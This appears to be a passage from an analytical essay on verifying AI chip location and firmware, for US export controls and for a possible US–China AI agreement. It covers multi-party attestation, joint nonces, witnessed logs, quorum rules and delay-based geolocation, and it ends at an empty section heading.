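For export controls, CSET's choice of a third party therefore looks right, but it would be hard to put in place. Nvidia would have a long head start during the testing period. By the time BIS certified anyone, several hundred thousand GPUs might already report to Nvidia, and their owners would probably resist installing a second system.

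A foreign government would see much less difference between the three operators. Nvidia is an American company, and a certified operator would need BIS's approval to stay in business. The US government could pressure either of them to hand over records or stop serving a particular country.

### The view of a state that does not run the server

Under an AI agreement with China, Chinese officials would learn very little from a report of "no violations" from an American-run server, because they would receive the same report if the operator had suppressed an alarm. The operator could also publish only genuine results while keeping a secret facility with 20,000 chips off the list and never sending those chips a challenge.

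False alarms would also worry friendly states. If the server wrongly reported that 500 chips had left a data center in Malaysia, BIS might refuse the owner's next license. Malaysian officials could send someone to count the chips, but they could not recheck the timing.

A state also gives away information when it lets a rival check its chips. IAPS says its mechanisms would not allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring", because they would let chip owners make verifiable claims about roughly where their chips were. But the uses it lists for regulators include locating a chip without any prior idea of where it is, and detecting large clusters that might be training AI models. It also suggests that regulators could roughly estimate a model's size. A government that could do this to another country's chips would have something very close to unilateral monitoring.

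The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that ping software could not read what a chip was computing or monitor its workload. This limits the surveillance, but the operator would still learn how much computing power a country has and where it is. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, told Marketplace (2025) that many potential buyers would be uncomfortable with this level of surveillance, and "rightly" so.

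The operator might also cut a country off. Withholding results does little harm as long as chips can run without a passing result. But IAPS discusses "region locking", which would disable a chip if the regulator could not verify its location, or slow its connections to other chips until the owner gave an explanation. Representative Foster's planned license requirement could have a similar effect. Under either rule, whoever ran the server could stop another country's chips by not responding to them. The operator might do this on its government's orders, or a broken cable might cause it accidentally.

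### China and the H20

China raised some of these fears publicly on July 31, 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20. Nvidia had designed this less powerful chip for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, and it demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks", according to Fortune (2025). Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) says that Nvidia also had to submit supporting materials.

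The regulator drew on the American debate to justify the summons. In its statement, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it said that US lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. These points show that an American proposal for tracking chips can make Chinese officials suspicious of chips that Nvidia has already designed, though neither is evidence that anyone had found a backdoor in an H20.

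Nvidia denied the allegation in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The post lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the chips' uses. A remote shutdown could do a lot of damage in these systems.

Nvidia's denial is plausible, because discovery of a backdoor would cost it sales worldwide. China may also have had commercial motives for the summons, since doubts about Nvidia help Chinese chipmakers. But Chinese officials had no easy way to test what Nvidia told them. Attestation would not have settled the question, because a chip with a backdoor in its approved firmware would still pass. Even if Nvidia handed over its source code and chip designs, officials would still have to check that the chips on sale matched them.

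The blog post objects to controls that could disable GPUs without the user's knowledge and consent. Fleet Intelligence can't switch anything off, but Nvidia plans to require it for foreign neoclouds, which will leave them less free to withhold consent.

### Whom export controls have to convince

Supporters of a central verifier argue that only the exporting state needs to be convinced that its export controls are being followed. Avellar defines verification as obtaining information that determines, with high confidence, whether someone has violated export controls. BIS is the party that needs this confidence, and the United States can refuse a license without China's agreement.

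The answer is enough for most of what BIS would do with the data. A wrong lead wastes some of BIS's time, but BIS can send an inspector before doing anything drastic. If Chinese officials say that the server is biased, BIS can continue as before.

But BIS needs other countries' cooperation for some of its work. Its inspectors can't enter a data center in Malaysia against the Malaysian government's wishes, and most of the landmark servers would have to be on foreign soil. Buyers could also switch to other products. Villasenor told Marketplace that tracking could backfire if the goal was to preserve American leadership in AI. How many customers would leave depends on how good the alternatives are, and a promise of quicker licenses might persuade many to accept the checks.

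China can also act on its objections by telling its companies not to buy a chip. That would suit Washington for most advanced chips, which it is trying to keep out of China. But Nvidia designed the H20 to be sold there legally, so any tracking on a chip like that would have to be acceptable to the Chinese regulator as well as to BIS.

The case for one central verifier fails for an agreement between rivals, where China would need convincing too. A verifier for American chips would also miss much of China's computing power. Huawei has allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Those chips would not carry Nvidia's keys, so a server that accepted only Nvidia's certificates could not check them.

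Avellar hopes that export controls will provide a chance to test mechanisms for future AI agreements. That seems reasonable for the timing software and the inspection routines, but export controls would not give China a reason to trust whoever runs the servers. That trust might come from converting the system later so that China could run its own checks.

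## How could rival states check the same chip?

Rival states could check the same chip if each ran its own verifier on the same signed evidence from the chip. Anyone with the right public keys can check a signature, so American and Chinese officials would not have to rely on each other to know whether a genuine chip had produced the evidence. They could still disagree about when the chip signed it, whether the chip's certificates were valid at the time, which firmware is acceptable, and where the chip was.

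Nobody appears to have built such a network for AI chips or published a full design for one. The steps below mostly combine standard methods from cryptography and distributed computing, and applying them to chips is an inference.

### Copying the evidence

Suppose a chip in a Chinese data center sends its report to a network of five nodes. Each node checks the signature, certificates and measurements, and these checks are calculations with fixed answers. If four nodes find the signature valid and the fifth finds it invalid, anyone can repeat the calculation to see which result is wrong, so there is no need for a vote. All five nodes would still depend on the manufacturer's keys.

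The chip's operator should not control what each node receives. *Handling Multiple Verifiers in the RATS Architecture* (Zhang, Labiod and colleagues, 2024), an expired IETF proposal, points out that under the passport model, a device that passes with one verifier and fails with another can forward only the favourable result. It proposes that the relying party send a single nonce, copy the device's reply to every verifier and collect the results itself. Rivals might not agree on a relying party to do this, but each node could forward whatever it receives to all the others. Any node can deliver the evidence because the signature protects it from changes on the way.

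Honest nodes can still reach different verdicts on identical evidence. Zhang and colleagues note that verifiers may hold different reference values or apply different policies. A policy might require an exact match with one approved version or accept any version from a set. If the American nodes accept only the latest firmware and the Chinese nodes accept the last three versions, a chip running the previous version will fail the American check and pass the Chinese one.

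The states could avoid most such disputes by agreeing on one policy and writing it as a program that every node runs. *TrustMee* (2026) describes a system in which evidence comes with the code for checking it. The verifier's signed result includes a hash of that code, which identifies the program that produced the verdict. The nodes would have to approve the hashes in advance; otherwise, an operator could supply a program that passes everything. A dishonest node could attach the right hash to a false verdict, but anyone with the evidence and the program could expose it by rerunning the check.

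Publishing the policy can show an attacker what the defences are, so in RFC 9334, Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping policies confidential where possible. The states could publish a minimum policy for the common verdict and run any further tests privately.

Revocation is mainly a timing problem. If Nvidia withdraws a certificate at noon, a node that checked at 11:55 will pass the chip and a node that checked at 12:05 will fail it. The network could prevent this by attaching one signed and dated revocation response to the evidence and having every node judge the chip by it.

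The table shows which disputes the nodes could settle by checking again.

| Question | Can another node recheck it? | What would settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Did a genuine chip sign this? | Yes | Repeating the calculation |
| Do the measurements match? | Yes, with the same reference values | Repeating the calculation |
| Were the certificates valid? | Yes, if someone kept the dated response | An agreed cut-off time |
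| Is this firmware acceptable? | Yes, if the policy is public | An agreed policy |
| Was the reply fresh? | Only if the node helped choose the nonce | A joint nonce |
| Where was the chip? | No, because the chip does not sign the delay | Trust in whoever ran the landmark servers |

### A nonce that nobody chooses alone

Only the party that picks a nonce can be sure that the reply is fresh. If a Chinese agency picked the nonce for a check on a Chinese data center, the agency could leak the number to the operator a week early. The operator could then have the chip sign it before loading different firmware.

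With a joint nonce, all the nodes judge the same evidence about the chip at a single moment. The simplest alternative is for each node to send its own nonce and get its own reply, and five replies a day would not burden a chip much. But those replies would describe different moments, so if one showed approved firmware and another did not, they could both be true.

The standard way for distrustful parties to produce a random number together is called commit and reveal:

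1. Each node picks a long random number *r*, keeps it secret, and publishes its hash, *H*(*r*). This is the node's commitment.
2. Once all the commitments have arrived, each node reveals its number.
3. Every node checks that the revealed numbers match the commitments, so nobody can change a number after seeing the others.
4. Every node joins the numbers end to end and hashes the result to get the nonce:

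*nonce* = *H*(*r*₁ ‖ *r*₂ ‖ … ‖ *r*ₙ)

where ‖ means joining end to end. If even one node picked its number at random and kept it secret until step 2, nobody could have known the nonce earlier. An American node that contributed a number would therefore know that the chip signed its reply after the reveal, even if the other four nodes were all working against it.

The last node to reveal its number has a small advantage, because it can work out the nonce from everyone else's numbers and then refuse to reveal its own. It can't choose the nonce, but it can stop the round. The other nodes could start again without it, and any honest node among them would keep the new nonce unpredictable. The record of commitments would also show which node had failed to reveal its number, and officials might notice if this always happened when the same data center was due for a check.

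A joint nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the signed measurements may be older. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a device may measure something at startup, store the value, and sign it much later. A joint nonce is also unsuitable for measuring distance, because every node knows it after the reveal and one of them could send it to a distant chip before the landmark server starts its clock. The landmark server therefore needs its own secret number to measure distance.

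### Epoch identifiers

A network that checked 100,000 chips a day could run a joint draw for each one, but sharing one number among many chips would be easier. RFC 9334 describes a way to do this with *epoch identifiers*. A distributor sends a new identifier to all chips and verifiers at regular intervals. Chips include the latest identifier in their evidence, and verifiers accept evidence that carries a recent one. The verifiers don't have to remember a separate nonce for each chip, and only the distributor needs a clock.

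*Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft IETF standard, defines formats for these identifiers and calls the distributor the "Epoch Bell". Under the draft, an identifier can go into the nonce field of existing data formats, so chips might not need to be redesigned to use one.

Sharing makes the check less precise. If the identifier changed every hour, an operator could have a chip sign its report at 1:05, load altered firmware, and submit the report at 1:50. The network could shorten the interval, but then more replies from honest operators with slow connections would arrive too late.

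For rivals, the larger problem is that the distributor of epoch identifiers becomes a central authority on time. According to RFC 9334, an attacker who tampers with the identifiers could hold every participant in one epoch forever. An attacker who withholds them from one participant can make its evidence permanently stale, and one who delays them can make a verifier accept old evidence as fresh. Protected channels that reveal missing or reordered messages help against the first two attacks but not against delay. A distributor that chose identifiers in advance could also leak them to a friendly operator.

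The nodes could produce each identifier themselves through commit and reveal, so they would not need to rely on a distributor. Twenty-four draws a day would give hourly identifiers for any number of chips. Each node would also know that an identifier was recent, because its own newly revealed number had gone into it.

### A log that looks the same to everyone

The network needs a record of its challenges, replies and verdicts. If one party keeps the record, it can show different people different versions, each of which looks complete on its own. For example, an American operator might show Chinese officials a log in which a data center in Nevada answered every challenge, and show American officials another in which 2,000 chips had stopped responding.

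An append-only log makes changes to old entries detectable. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any old entry changes the root. At regular intervals the operator signs a *checkpoint*, which contains the current root and the number of entries. A reader who has a checkpoint can ask for a short proof that a given entry is in the log, or that a newer checkpoint only adds to an older one. For a log of a million entries, the first kind of proof needs about 20 hashes, because doubling 20 times gives about a million.

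An operator could still keep two logs, so several parties act as *witnesses* to catch this. Each witness receives every checkpoint, confirms that it extends the last one, adds its own signature, and compares checkpoints with the other witnesses. Suppose the American witness has one root for the first 50,000 entries and the Chinese witness has another, both signed by the operator. Together, the two signed roots would prove to any country that the operator cheated. Web browsers already use public logs, in a system called Certificate Transparency, to help detect wrongly issued website certificates.

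Witnesses can't detect an event that the operator never recorded. The network should therefore log each challenge before sending it to the chip. If no reply follows, every witness can see the gap, and someone has to explain it. The log can hold hashes of the evidence instead of the evidence itself, so a witness doesn't need to read the evidence to confirm that nobody has changed it.

### How many nodes must agree?

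If the network has to give a single verdict, the states must choose a quorum. Suppose there are *n* nodes and a chip passes if at least *k* of them pass it. Then:

- *k* colluding nodes can force a pass for a bad chip.
- *n* − *k* + 1 colluding nodes can block a good chip, because fewer than *k* nodes are left to pass it.

To resist *f* dishonest nodes in both directions, *k* has to be larger than *f*, so that the dishonest nodes can't force a pass. It also has to be no larger than *n* − *f*, so that the honest nodes can reach it by themselves:

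*f* + 1 ≤ *k* ≤ *n* − *f*

A suitable *k* exists only if *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1. Three nodes can resist one dishonest node, and five can resist two. This assumes that the honest nodes agree, so they need the same evidence, nonce and policy before they vote.

The states might also want the nodes to keep one shared log, with every event in an agreed order. The order could matter if, for example, a manufacturer revoked a certificate at about the time of a check. Keeping a shared log takes more nodes, because on an unreliable network nobody can tell a node that will never answer from one that is slow. If *f* of the *n* nodes might never answer, the others must be able to proceed after hearing from *n* − *f*. But some of the nodes that answer may be dishonest and may send conflicting messages to different groups.

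Any two groups of *n* − *f* nodes have at least *n* − 2*f* members in common. At least one shared member must be honest to prevent the groups from settling on conflicting orders, so the groups must share at least *f* + 1 members. This gives *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, or *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. The network needs at least four nodes to tolerate one dishonest node, and seven to tolerate two. A five-node network could outvote two dishonest nodes on a verdict, but it could guarantee a common order only if no more than one node were dishonest.

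The states may not need that guarantee. If one operator keeps the log and the others witness it, they will discover cheating only after it happens, but that is probably good enough for a treaty under which any response would take days or weeks.

### Five nodes, three parties

Suppose the United States runs two nodes, China runs two, an international body runs one, and a chip must pass at three of the five. By the formula, this network resists two dishonest nodes, so neither state alone can force or block a verdict.

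But each government's two nodes would almost certainly vote together on anything important. Suppose the American nodes fail a chip in a Chinese data center because the US government considers its firmware unacceptable, while the Chinese nodes pass it. The chip needs three of the five votes to pass, so the international node decides the result, as it would in any such split between the two states.

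The international node would therefore be an attractive target. A state that secretly controlled it would have three votes and could decide every case. The formula still holds, because it promises protection against two dishonest nodes and here there would be three. But a state that already has two nodes needs to bribe or hack only one more. Knocking the international node offline would also help whichever side wanted the chip to fail, because the chip could then get no more than two passes.

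Changing the quorum doesn't solve the problem. The table assumes that each state's nodes vote together.

| Passes needed | Who can pass a chip | Who can block a pass | Role of the international node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any party alone | Only all three together | Can pass any chip |
| 2 | Either state alone | Only both states together | None |
| 3 | Any two parties | Any two parties | Decides every split between the states |
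| 4 | Only both states together | Either state alone | None |
| 5 | Only all three together | Any party alone | Holds a veto |

If a chip needed only two passes, China could approve its own chips. If it needed four, the United States could fail every Chinese chip, and China could fail every American one. Requiring three is the only workable choice unless both states want a veto, and it gives the international body the deciding vote.

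Three nodes, one for each party, with a quorum of two would produce the same results. A state's second node helps if the first breaks down, but it gives the other state no extra reason to trust the verdict.

More neutral parties would help. If each state ran two nodes, three separate neutral bodies ran one each, and the quorum were four, a state would need two of the neutral nodes to reach the quorum without its rival. Finding three organizations that are independent of one another and acceptable to both governments would be difficult. If all three ran the same software, one hidden flaw could compromise all of them.

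Zhang and colleagues suggest majority voting as one possible rule when verifiers follow the same standard. They also propose a "Verifier Manager" that recommends verifiers and lowers the reputation of those that return minority results. A verifier that keeps disagreeing with the rest may well be faulty in a commercial network, but among rival states it could be the only one correctly reporting a violation, and it would lose reputation for doing so.

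### Letting each state reach its own verdict

The states could also share the evidence, the joint nonce and the witnessed log, but each judge the evidence for itself and act on its own conclusion. Without a common verdict, nobody could outvote the United States about a Chinese chip, and there would be no neutral node to bribe.

Arms control has precedents for both approaches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union used their own national institutions to check each other's compliance, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance with multilateral nuclear agreements.

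The disadvantage of separate verdicts is that nobody can give an official answer. If American officials fail 500 Chinese chips, China may call it a pretext, and a smaller country without its own node has to decide whom to believe. But both sides would have the same signed reports, so although they might disagree about whether the firmware was acceptable, neither could plausibly deny what the chips had reported.

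If two rival states would respond to a failed check with a diplomatic complaint or an inspection, separate verdicts look better. They need a quorum mainly when something happens automatically, such as a chip shutting down because it has not received a license.

In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider licensing systems in which several parties must cooperate cryptographically to issue a license. If the rules require unanimity, every key holder has a veto, and destroying any one of five sites holding keys would end all future licensing. They therefore say other voting rules deserve serious consideration.

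Baker and colleagues describe a way for the inspecting party to see licenses without being able to refuse them. A known set of the inspected state's own chips would approve license requests, and the inspecting party would monitor all communication with those chips. Losing these chips would leave the inspected state without licenses, so it might worry about sabotage and could keep backups in highly secure places. This seems easier for a rival to accept than a quorum that can switch off its data centers, though the rival would have to let a foreign party monitor some of its most important machines.

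### Verifiers that trust one another

*Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer IETF draft, covers machines made of parts from several suppliers, such as a server with one company's processor and another's GPUs. Despite its title, it solves a different problem from a multi-party verifier network. In such a machine, one verifier may not know enough to judge every part, and a manufacturer may not want to give its reference values to an outsider. The draft therefore divides the evidence among specialist verifiers, in two main patterns.

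In the *hierarchical* pattern, a lead verifier receives all the evidence, splits it by component, and sends each part to the verifier for that component. It then combines their results into one verdict and may apply its own policies. In the *cascaded* pattern, the evidence passes along a chain of verifiers. Each one judges the parts it understands and sends the evidence and the results so far to the next. The verifiers then pass the combined verdict back up the chain.

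The hierarchical pattern assumes that the lead verifier and the component verifiers fully trust each other, while a cascade requires the relying party to trust every verifier in the chain. The lead verifier checks freshness in the hierarchical pattern, and the first verifier does so in a cascade. Deshpande and colleagues call a compromised lead verifier "a single point of failure from a trust perspective", since it could approve bad machines, combine results wrongly or leak evidence. In a cascade, any compromised verifier could block or manipulate the process.

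If the United States and China divided the work by component, an American verifier would probably judge Nvidia's chips and a Chinese verifier would judge Huawei's, because those are the chips each knows best. Each country would then be checking its own companies' chips. Rivals therefore need both verifiers to judge both kinds of chip.

Some of the draft's safeguards would still be useful. Each component verifier must sign its own partial result, so a lead verifier can't forge one, and the freshness value must be sent with the evidence and results. The draft also recommends that verifiers attest to each other before exchanging messages. People from Arm, Huawei's French subsidiary and a German research institute wrote it, and the contributors include an Nvidia engineer, so companies on both sides of the chip rivalry can evidently cooperate on common formats. But the draft is informational,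 was due to expire on November 6, 2026, and doesn't address what to do when verifiers disagree about the same evidence, a question the earlier proposal raised.

### Who inspects whom in the treaty proposals

Researchers who study AI treaties have said much more about how to check compliance than about who should do it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations, and four include verification features built into the chips. The paper leaves out institutional design and frictions over sovereignty, so it doesn't cover who would run a verifier.

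Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) comes closest to the rivals' situation. They suggest reading it as an answer to how the American and Chinese governments would check each other under a bilateral agreement, and they assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

Their proposals mix central and shared control. Data center operators would register their chips with a central regulator, and international inspectors would visit, count a sample of the chips and set up cameras. The parties would jointly monitor the entrances through which chips could leave, as parties to earlier arms control agreements did at weapons sites. They also describe servers around the world that would check chips remotely by timing their replies, but in their main discussion they don't specify who would run the servers. They expected sufficiently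 secure on-chip features to take at least two years, whereas inspections could start as soon as governments allowed them. If they are right, rivals would probably begin with inspections and add shared attestation later.

Baker and colleagues say they examine protocols, not which organizations should carry them out. The inspecting party in their framework could be a government body or a third party. They separate checking from punishment, as the nuclear system does, where the IAEA checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A chip network could work the same way, with the nodes reporting failures and governments deciding how to respond.

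Harack and colleagues describe further institutional options. In direct verification, a state or an international body examines another state's activities itself. In indirect verification, it relies on an intermediary, such as the inspected country's own regulator. States could also send experts to review one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force, the international anti-money-laundering body, already do. Inspecting states are likely to prefer direct checks, which give more reliable information, while inspected states are likely to prefer indirect ones, which protect their secrets. Under a mutual agreement, the United States and China would each inspect the other and be inspected.

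The report takes no position on whether an AI agreement needs an international institution, but it says institutions are particularly valuable when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together. If only two states are involved, that is another reason to consider having each reach its own verdict.

It also describes a place where a neutral node might run. A third country or an international body would control a data center that both rivals had inspected and continued to monitor, and normally nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. The data center would be meant for running sensitive checks on AI workloads, but it could also house the international node in the five-node example. Joint monitoring would make that node harder to capture secretly, but Harack and colleagues say such a facility would still face security problems with no publicly known robust solution.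 They suggest building several in different countries, so that no host could extract concessions by threatening to shut one down.

The closest match to a multi-party verifier network is in one of their footnotes, about devices that record cryptographic fingerprints of the data moving through a data center. If the parties cannot all trust a single device, the inspected state, the inspecting state and a credible third party could each supply one. All three devices would fingerprint the same traffic, and any mismatch would alert everyone. If attestation worked the same way, a differing result from one node could trigger an investigation but could not fail a chip. A state could still waste inspectors' time with false alarms, so the agreement might have to limit how many each side could raise in a year.

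## What changes when rival states run the servers that check location?

When rival states run the landmark servers, they have to decide whose delay measurements to trust. Any state can recheck a chip's signature, but not the delay that another state's server reports. To trust a reported location, a state therefore needs either its own landmark server near the chip or short delays reported by so many other servers that the reports can't all have been falsified.

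This matters less with a central verifier. According to Avellar, Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location checks that time chips' replies to Nvidia-run servers. BIS could audit those servers under American law, but Chinese officials could not.

### What a dishonest landmark can do

A short reading from an honest landmark is enough to show that a chip is near, because slow networks and stalling operators can make the reading too long but nothing can make it too short.

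*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a dishonest landmark can report any delay. Its owner could invent a short delay to vouch for a diverted chip, or a long one to withhold confirmation from a chip that is where it should be. A long delay is safer to fake, because real networks often produce long delays. If an American landmark reported 40 milliseconds for every chip in a Chinese-owned data center, its owner could blame a congested cable.

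The owner could also lie about where the landmark is. If a server registered in Singapore were really in Guangzhou, it would get fast, genuine replies from a chip in nearby Shenzhen, and the chip would appear to be near Singapore. A registered location can also be wrong by accident. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* used 169 public measurement probes to time a rented machine with an Nvidia B200 GPU. One probe reported a round trip of under a millisecond, which was physically impossible from its distant registered location, so that location was apparently wrong. The researchers could safely discard the reading because the other 168 probes agreed on a location and nobody was coordinating false readings.

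Landmarks can test one another's locations with the same timing method. A server in Guangzhou can't answer a landmark in Singapore in under about 17 milliseconds. But an owner who kept that server's key on machines in both cities could pass this test.

In a follow-up IAPS design, landmarks would run in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, and attest to their measurement software. This would help more against hackers than against a state that owns the server, because the state also controls the building, the cable and perhaps the clock that the software reads.

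### How many landmarks must agree?

Suppose that at most *f* of the landmarks near a declared site are dishonest. A landmark confirms the site if its reading is short enough to rule out every place where the chip is not supposed to be. Then:

1. If the chip is in a forbidden place, no honest landmark can get a short enough reading. Only dishonest landmarks will confirm the site, so there will be at most *f* confirmations.
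2. If *f* + 1 landmarks confirm the site, at least one of them is honest, and one honest short reading is enough.
3. If *f* or fewer confirm it, they could all be lying, so the readings prove nothing.

The rule is therefore *f* + 1 confirmations. Unlike in a majority vote, long readings don't count against short ones. If at most two landmarks are dishonest (*f* = 2), three short readings are enough to confirm the chip's location, even if seven other landmarks report long ones.

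When the landmarks are close together, the same reasoning gives a distance. Sort the readings from shortest to longest and use the one in position *f* + 1:

*D* ≤ 150 × *t*₍*f*+1₎

where *D* is the chip's greatest possible distance from the landmarks in kilometres and *t* is in milliseconds. The formula uses the vacuum limit.

For example, a chip might be declared to be in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore. Malaysia is a known smuggling route, and Transformer describes shell companies importing chips there legally, relabelling them and shipping them to China. Three landmark servers in Singapore would time the chip's replies, one run by the United States, one by China and one by a neutral body.

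Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A signal needs about 17 milliseconds to go there and back at the speed of light in a vacuum, and about 26 through fibre. A genuine reply in under 17 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen. Hainan, China's southern island province, is about 2,000 km away, so ruling it out takes a reply in under about 13 milliseconds.

The table shows what happens when one of the three landmarks lies. The readings are invented for illustration, and two confirmations are needed.

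| Where the chip is | Honest readings | False reading | Second-shortest reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | 3 and 4 ms | 40 ms | 4 ms | Within 600 km, so confirmed |
| Shenzhen | 38 and 41 ms | 3 ms | 38 ms | Within 5,700 km, so not confirmed |
| Johor, with one slow connection | 3 and 25 ms | 40 ms | 25 ms | Within 3,750 km, so not confirmed |

The dishonest landmark could pass the chip in Shenzhen if one short reading were enough, or block the honest chip in Johor if all three had to be short. Requiring two short readings prevents both, but the last row shows that one false reading and one slow connection can together leave an honest chip unconfirmed.

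Repeating a slow measurement helps if the cause is temporary congestion, but not if traffic always takes an indirect route. The states could allow for such routes by adding landmarks. If up to *f* landmarks might report false measurements and slow connections might affect *s* of the honest ones, the states need at least 2*f* + *s* + 1 landmarks. For one false reporter and one slow connection, they need at least four.

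A state that falsified the results from one of its landmarks would probably falsify the results from all of them, just as it would have all its verifier nodes vote the same way, so the simplest rule is to count one confirmation per party. With two states and a neutral body, two of the three must confirm, and the neutral body again decides whenever the states disagree.

A state with its own landmark near the chip doesn't need the *f* + 1 rule to reach its own verdict. If the American landmark measures 4 milliseconds, American officials know that the chip is near it, whatever the other landmarks report. The rule is for countries without a landmark nearby and for agreements that require a common verdict.

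### What happened in tests

Researchers have built systems of this kind for privacy networks and blockchains, whose members may also have reasons to lie about their location. Tests of these systems did not involve AI chips, so they show how well the timing methods work but not how a chip's signing delay would affect those methods.

*VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) describes a system with no trusted landmarks. Each server times signals to a few dozen others, chosen using a random number that nobody controls, so dishonest servers can't arrange to be measured only by their accomplices. Each pair takes measurements in both directions and publishes the shortest times, which anyone can use to calculate the locations. In a trial on 943 European servers in the Nym privacy network, the median error was 60 km, but some very large errors raised the average to 178 km.

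Kohls and Diaz also simulated attacks on a network of 1,000 servers. When 20% of the servers were dishonest, the system accepted no false locations but rejected 23 of the 800 honest servers. At 30%, it accepted its first false locations, 3 out of 300, and rejected 105 of the 700 honest servers. If a chip network behaved similarly, dishonest landmarks would cause false accusations well before they could hide diverted chips.

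Sheng and colleagues' system uses the *f* + 1 reasoning directly. For each compass direction from the claimed location, it calculates how far away the target could be according to each server. It discards the *f* smallest estimates, because dishonest servers may have invented them, and uses the next smallest as the limit.

With 450 servers timing targets across the United States, the system confirmed about 45% of honest targets to within 100 km of their claimed locations and about 95% to within 1,000 km. The researchers also tested 206 servers in places such as Mexico, Canada and Cuba that falsely claimed to be in the United States. A 1,000 km cut-off rejected all 206, but also about 5% of the honest targets. With only 37 timing servers, the same cut-off rejected 15% of honest targets.

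Those results assumed that every timing server was honest. The system could tolerate only about 2% of servers being dishonest, or nine out of 450, at an error rate of 12%. The shortest readings are usually the most informative, so discarding them to guard against false ones makes the result less precise. If the United States and China each ran half the servers, each country would have to allow for 50% being dishonest.

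Sheng and colleagues also assumed that dishonest servers would be scattered at random. A state's servers would probably be concentrated in its own territory, and might be the only ones near its data centers. Discarding their readings could leave only distant servers, whose readings would be too long to be useful.

The conversion from delay to distance would be another problem for rivals. It uses a curve learned from ordinary internet traffic, and a state with a private fibre line could send signals faster than that curve assumes. With a limit based on the speed of light in fibre, only about 67% of the honest targets came within 1,000 km, compared with 95% for the learned curve. Rivals who wanted certainty would need a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, which would do worse still.

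How much a false reading matters depends on geography. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks moved a target's estimated location by about 700 km. An error of that size could make a chip in the Chinese city of Qingdao appear to be in Seoul, about 600 km away, but it would not make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor.

### Landmarks on a rival's soil

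For export controls, most landmarks can be in friendly countries, because BIS mainly wants to know that a chip has not gone to China. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that this would take 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. The total is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, the same range Avellar gives. Two rival governments could easily afford a full set each.

Rival states would find it harder to get permission to put landmark servers where they need them. Verifying an agreement between them might require showing that a chip was in a declared Chinese data center and not in a secret one elsewhere in China. A landmark in Seoul couldn't show this. Beijing is about 950 km from Seoul and Shanghai is about 870 km, so any reading consistent with a chip in Beijing is also consistent with one in Shanghai. The United States would need landmarks close to China's data centers, and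 China would need them close to data centers in places such as Virginia and Texas.

Measurements in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* show that closer probes can set much tighter limits on a machine's location. The round trip between the B200 GPU and its nearest probe took 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 km of the probe if the signal travelled by fibre. For an older V100 GPU in an area with fewer probes, the best limit was 298 km. In another test, the researchers timed connections from a machine in Sofia to 30 reference points. The tightest limit was 3,168 km, and the timings didn't rule out that the machine was in Reykjavik.

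The landmarks should also surround the data center. In Kohls and Diaz's simulations, 95% of the failed checks on servers in Spain, at the corner of Europe, used landmarks that were mostly on one side, compared with about 20% for servers in Romania. A state that ran the only landmarks on one side of a data center would have more influence over the result than its share of the landmarks suggests.

Hosting a rival's landmark servers raises security problems for both sides. IAPS warns that Chinese military agents could physically attack landmarks in China, although landmarks there would give more precise locations. The United States would probably want sealed racks, cameras and the right to visit and replace its servers. China would want to be sure that the servers only measured how quickly chips respond. An embassy would protect a server from tampering, but it might be far from the data center,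 and its internet connection would still run through the host country's networks.

A host that controls those networks can interfere with location checks. Kohls and Diaz note that a network operator can always delay traffic between honest servers, and that this is hard to distinguish from poor network conditions. In its follow-up design, IAPS acknowledges that China's Great Firewall and the structure of its networks may cause long delays and unexpected routes. IAPS considers this a minor problem because export controls need accurate readings mainly in permitted countries. An agreement between the United States and China, however, would depend on accurate readings inside China.

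The agreement could give the host a reason to keep its connections fast. For example, if no foreign landmark confirmed a chip's location for two weeks, the agreement could treat the chip as missing until inspectors had seen it. China might then lay a dedicated fibre from each American landmark to the data center. But the same rule would give the United States a reason to report falsely long delays.

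A second clock could help with that. China could attach its own timing device to the cable right beside the American landmark, and the United States could do the same beside Chinese landmarks. The landmark and the added device would both record when the challenge left and when the reply returned, so their readings should be almost identical. If one showed 40 milliseconds and the other showed 1, both governments would know that one device was faulty or dishonest, though not which. No published proposal for AI chips seems to include this, but it resembles the idea in Harack and colleagues' report of having several parties monitor the same data center traffic.

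Someone would still have to settle the dispute. Avellar describes random return requests that give an owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Rivals could set up a jointly staffed office for this. Prompt delivery would be good evidence that the chip was in the country, but not that it was in the declared data center, since a chip from a secret site in Shanghai could reach Beijing within a day. Inspectors would have to visit the data center to confirm that chips were there.

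### Accomplices near the landmarks

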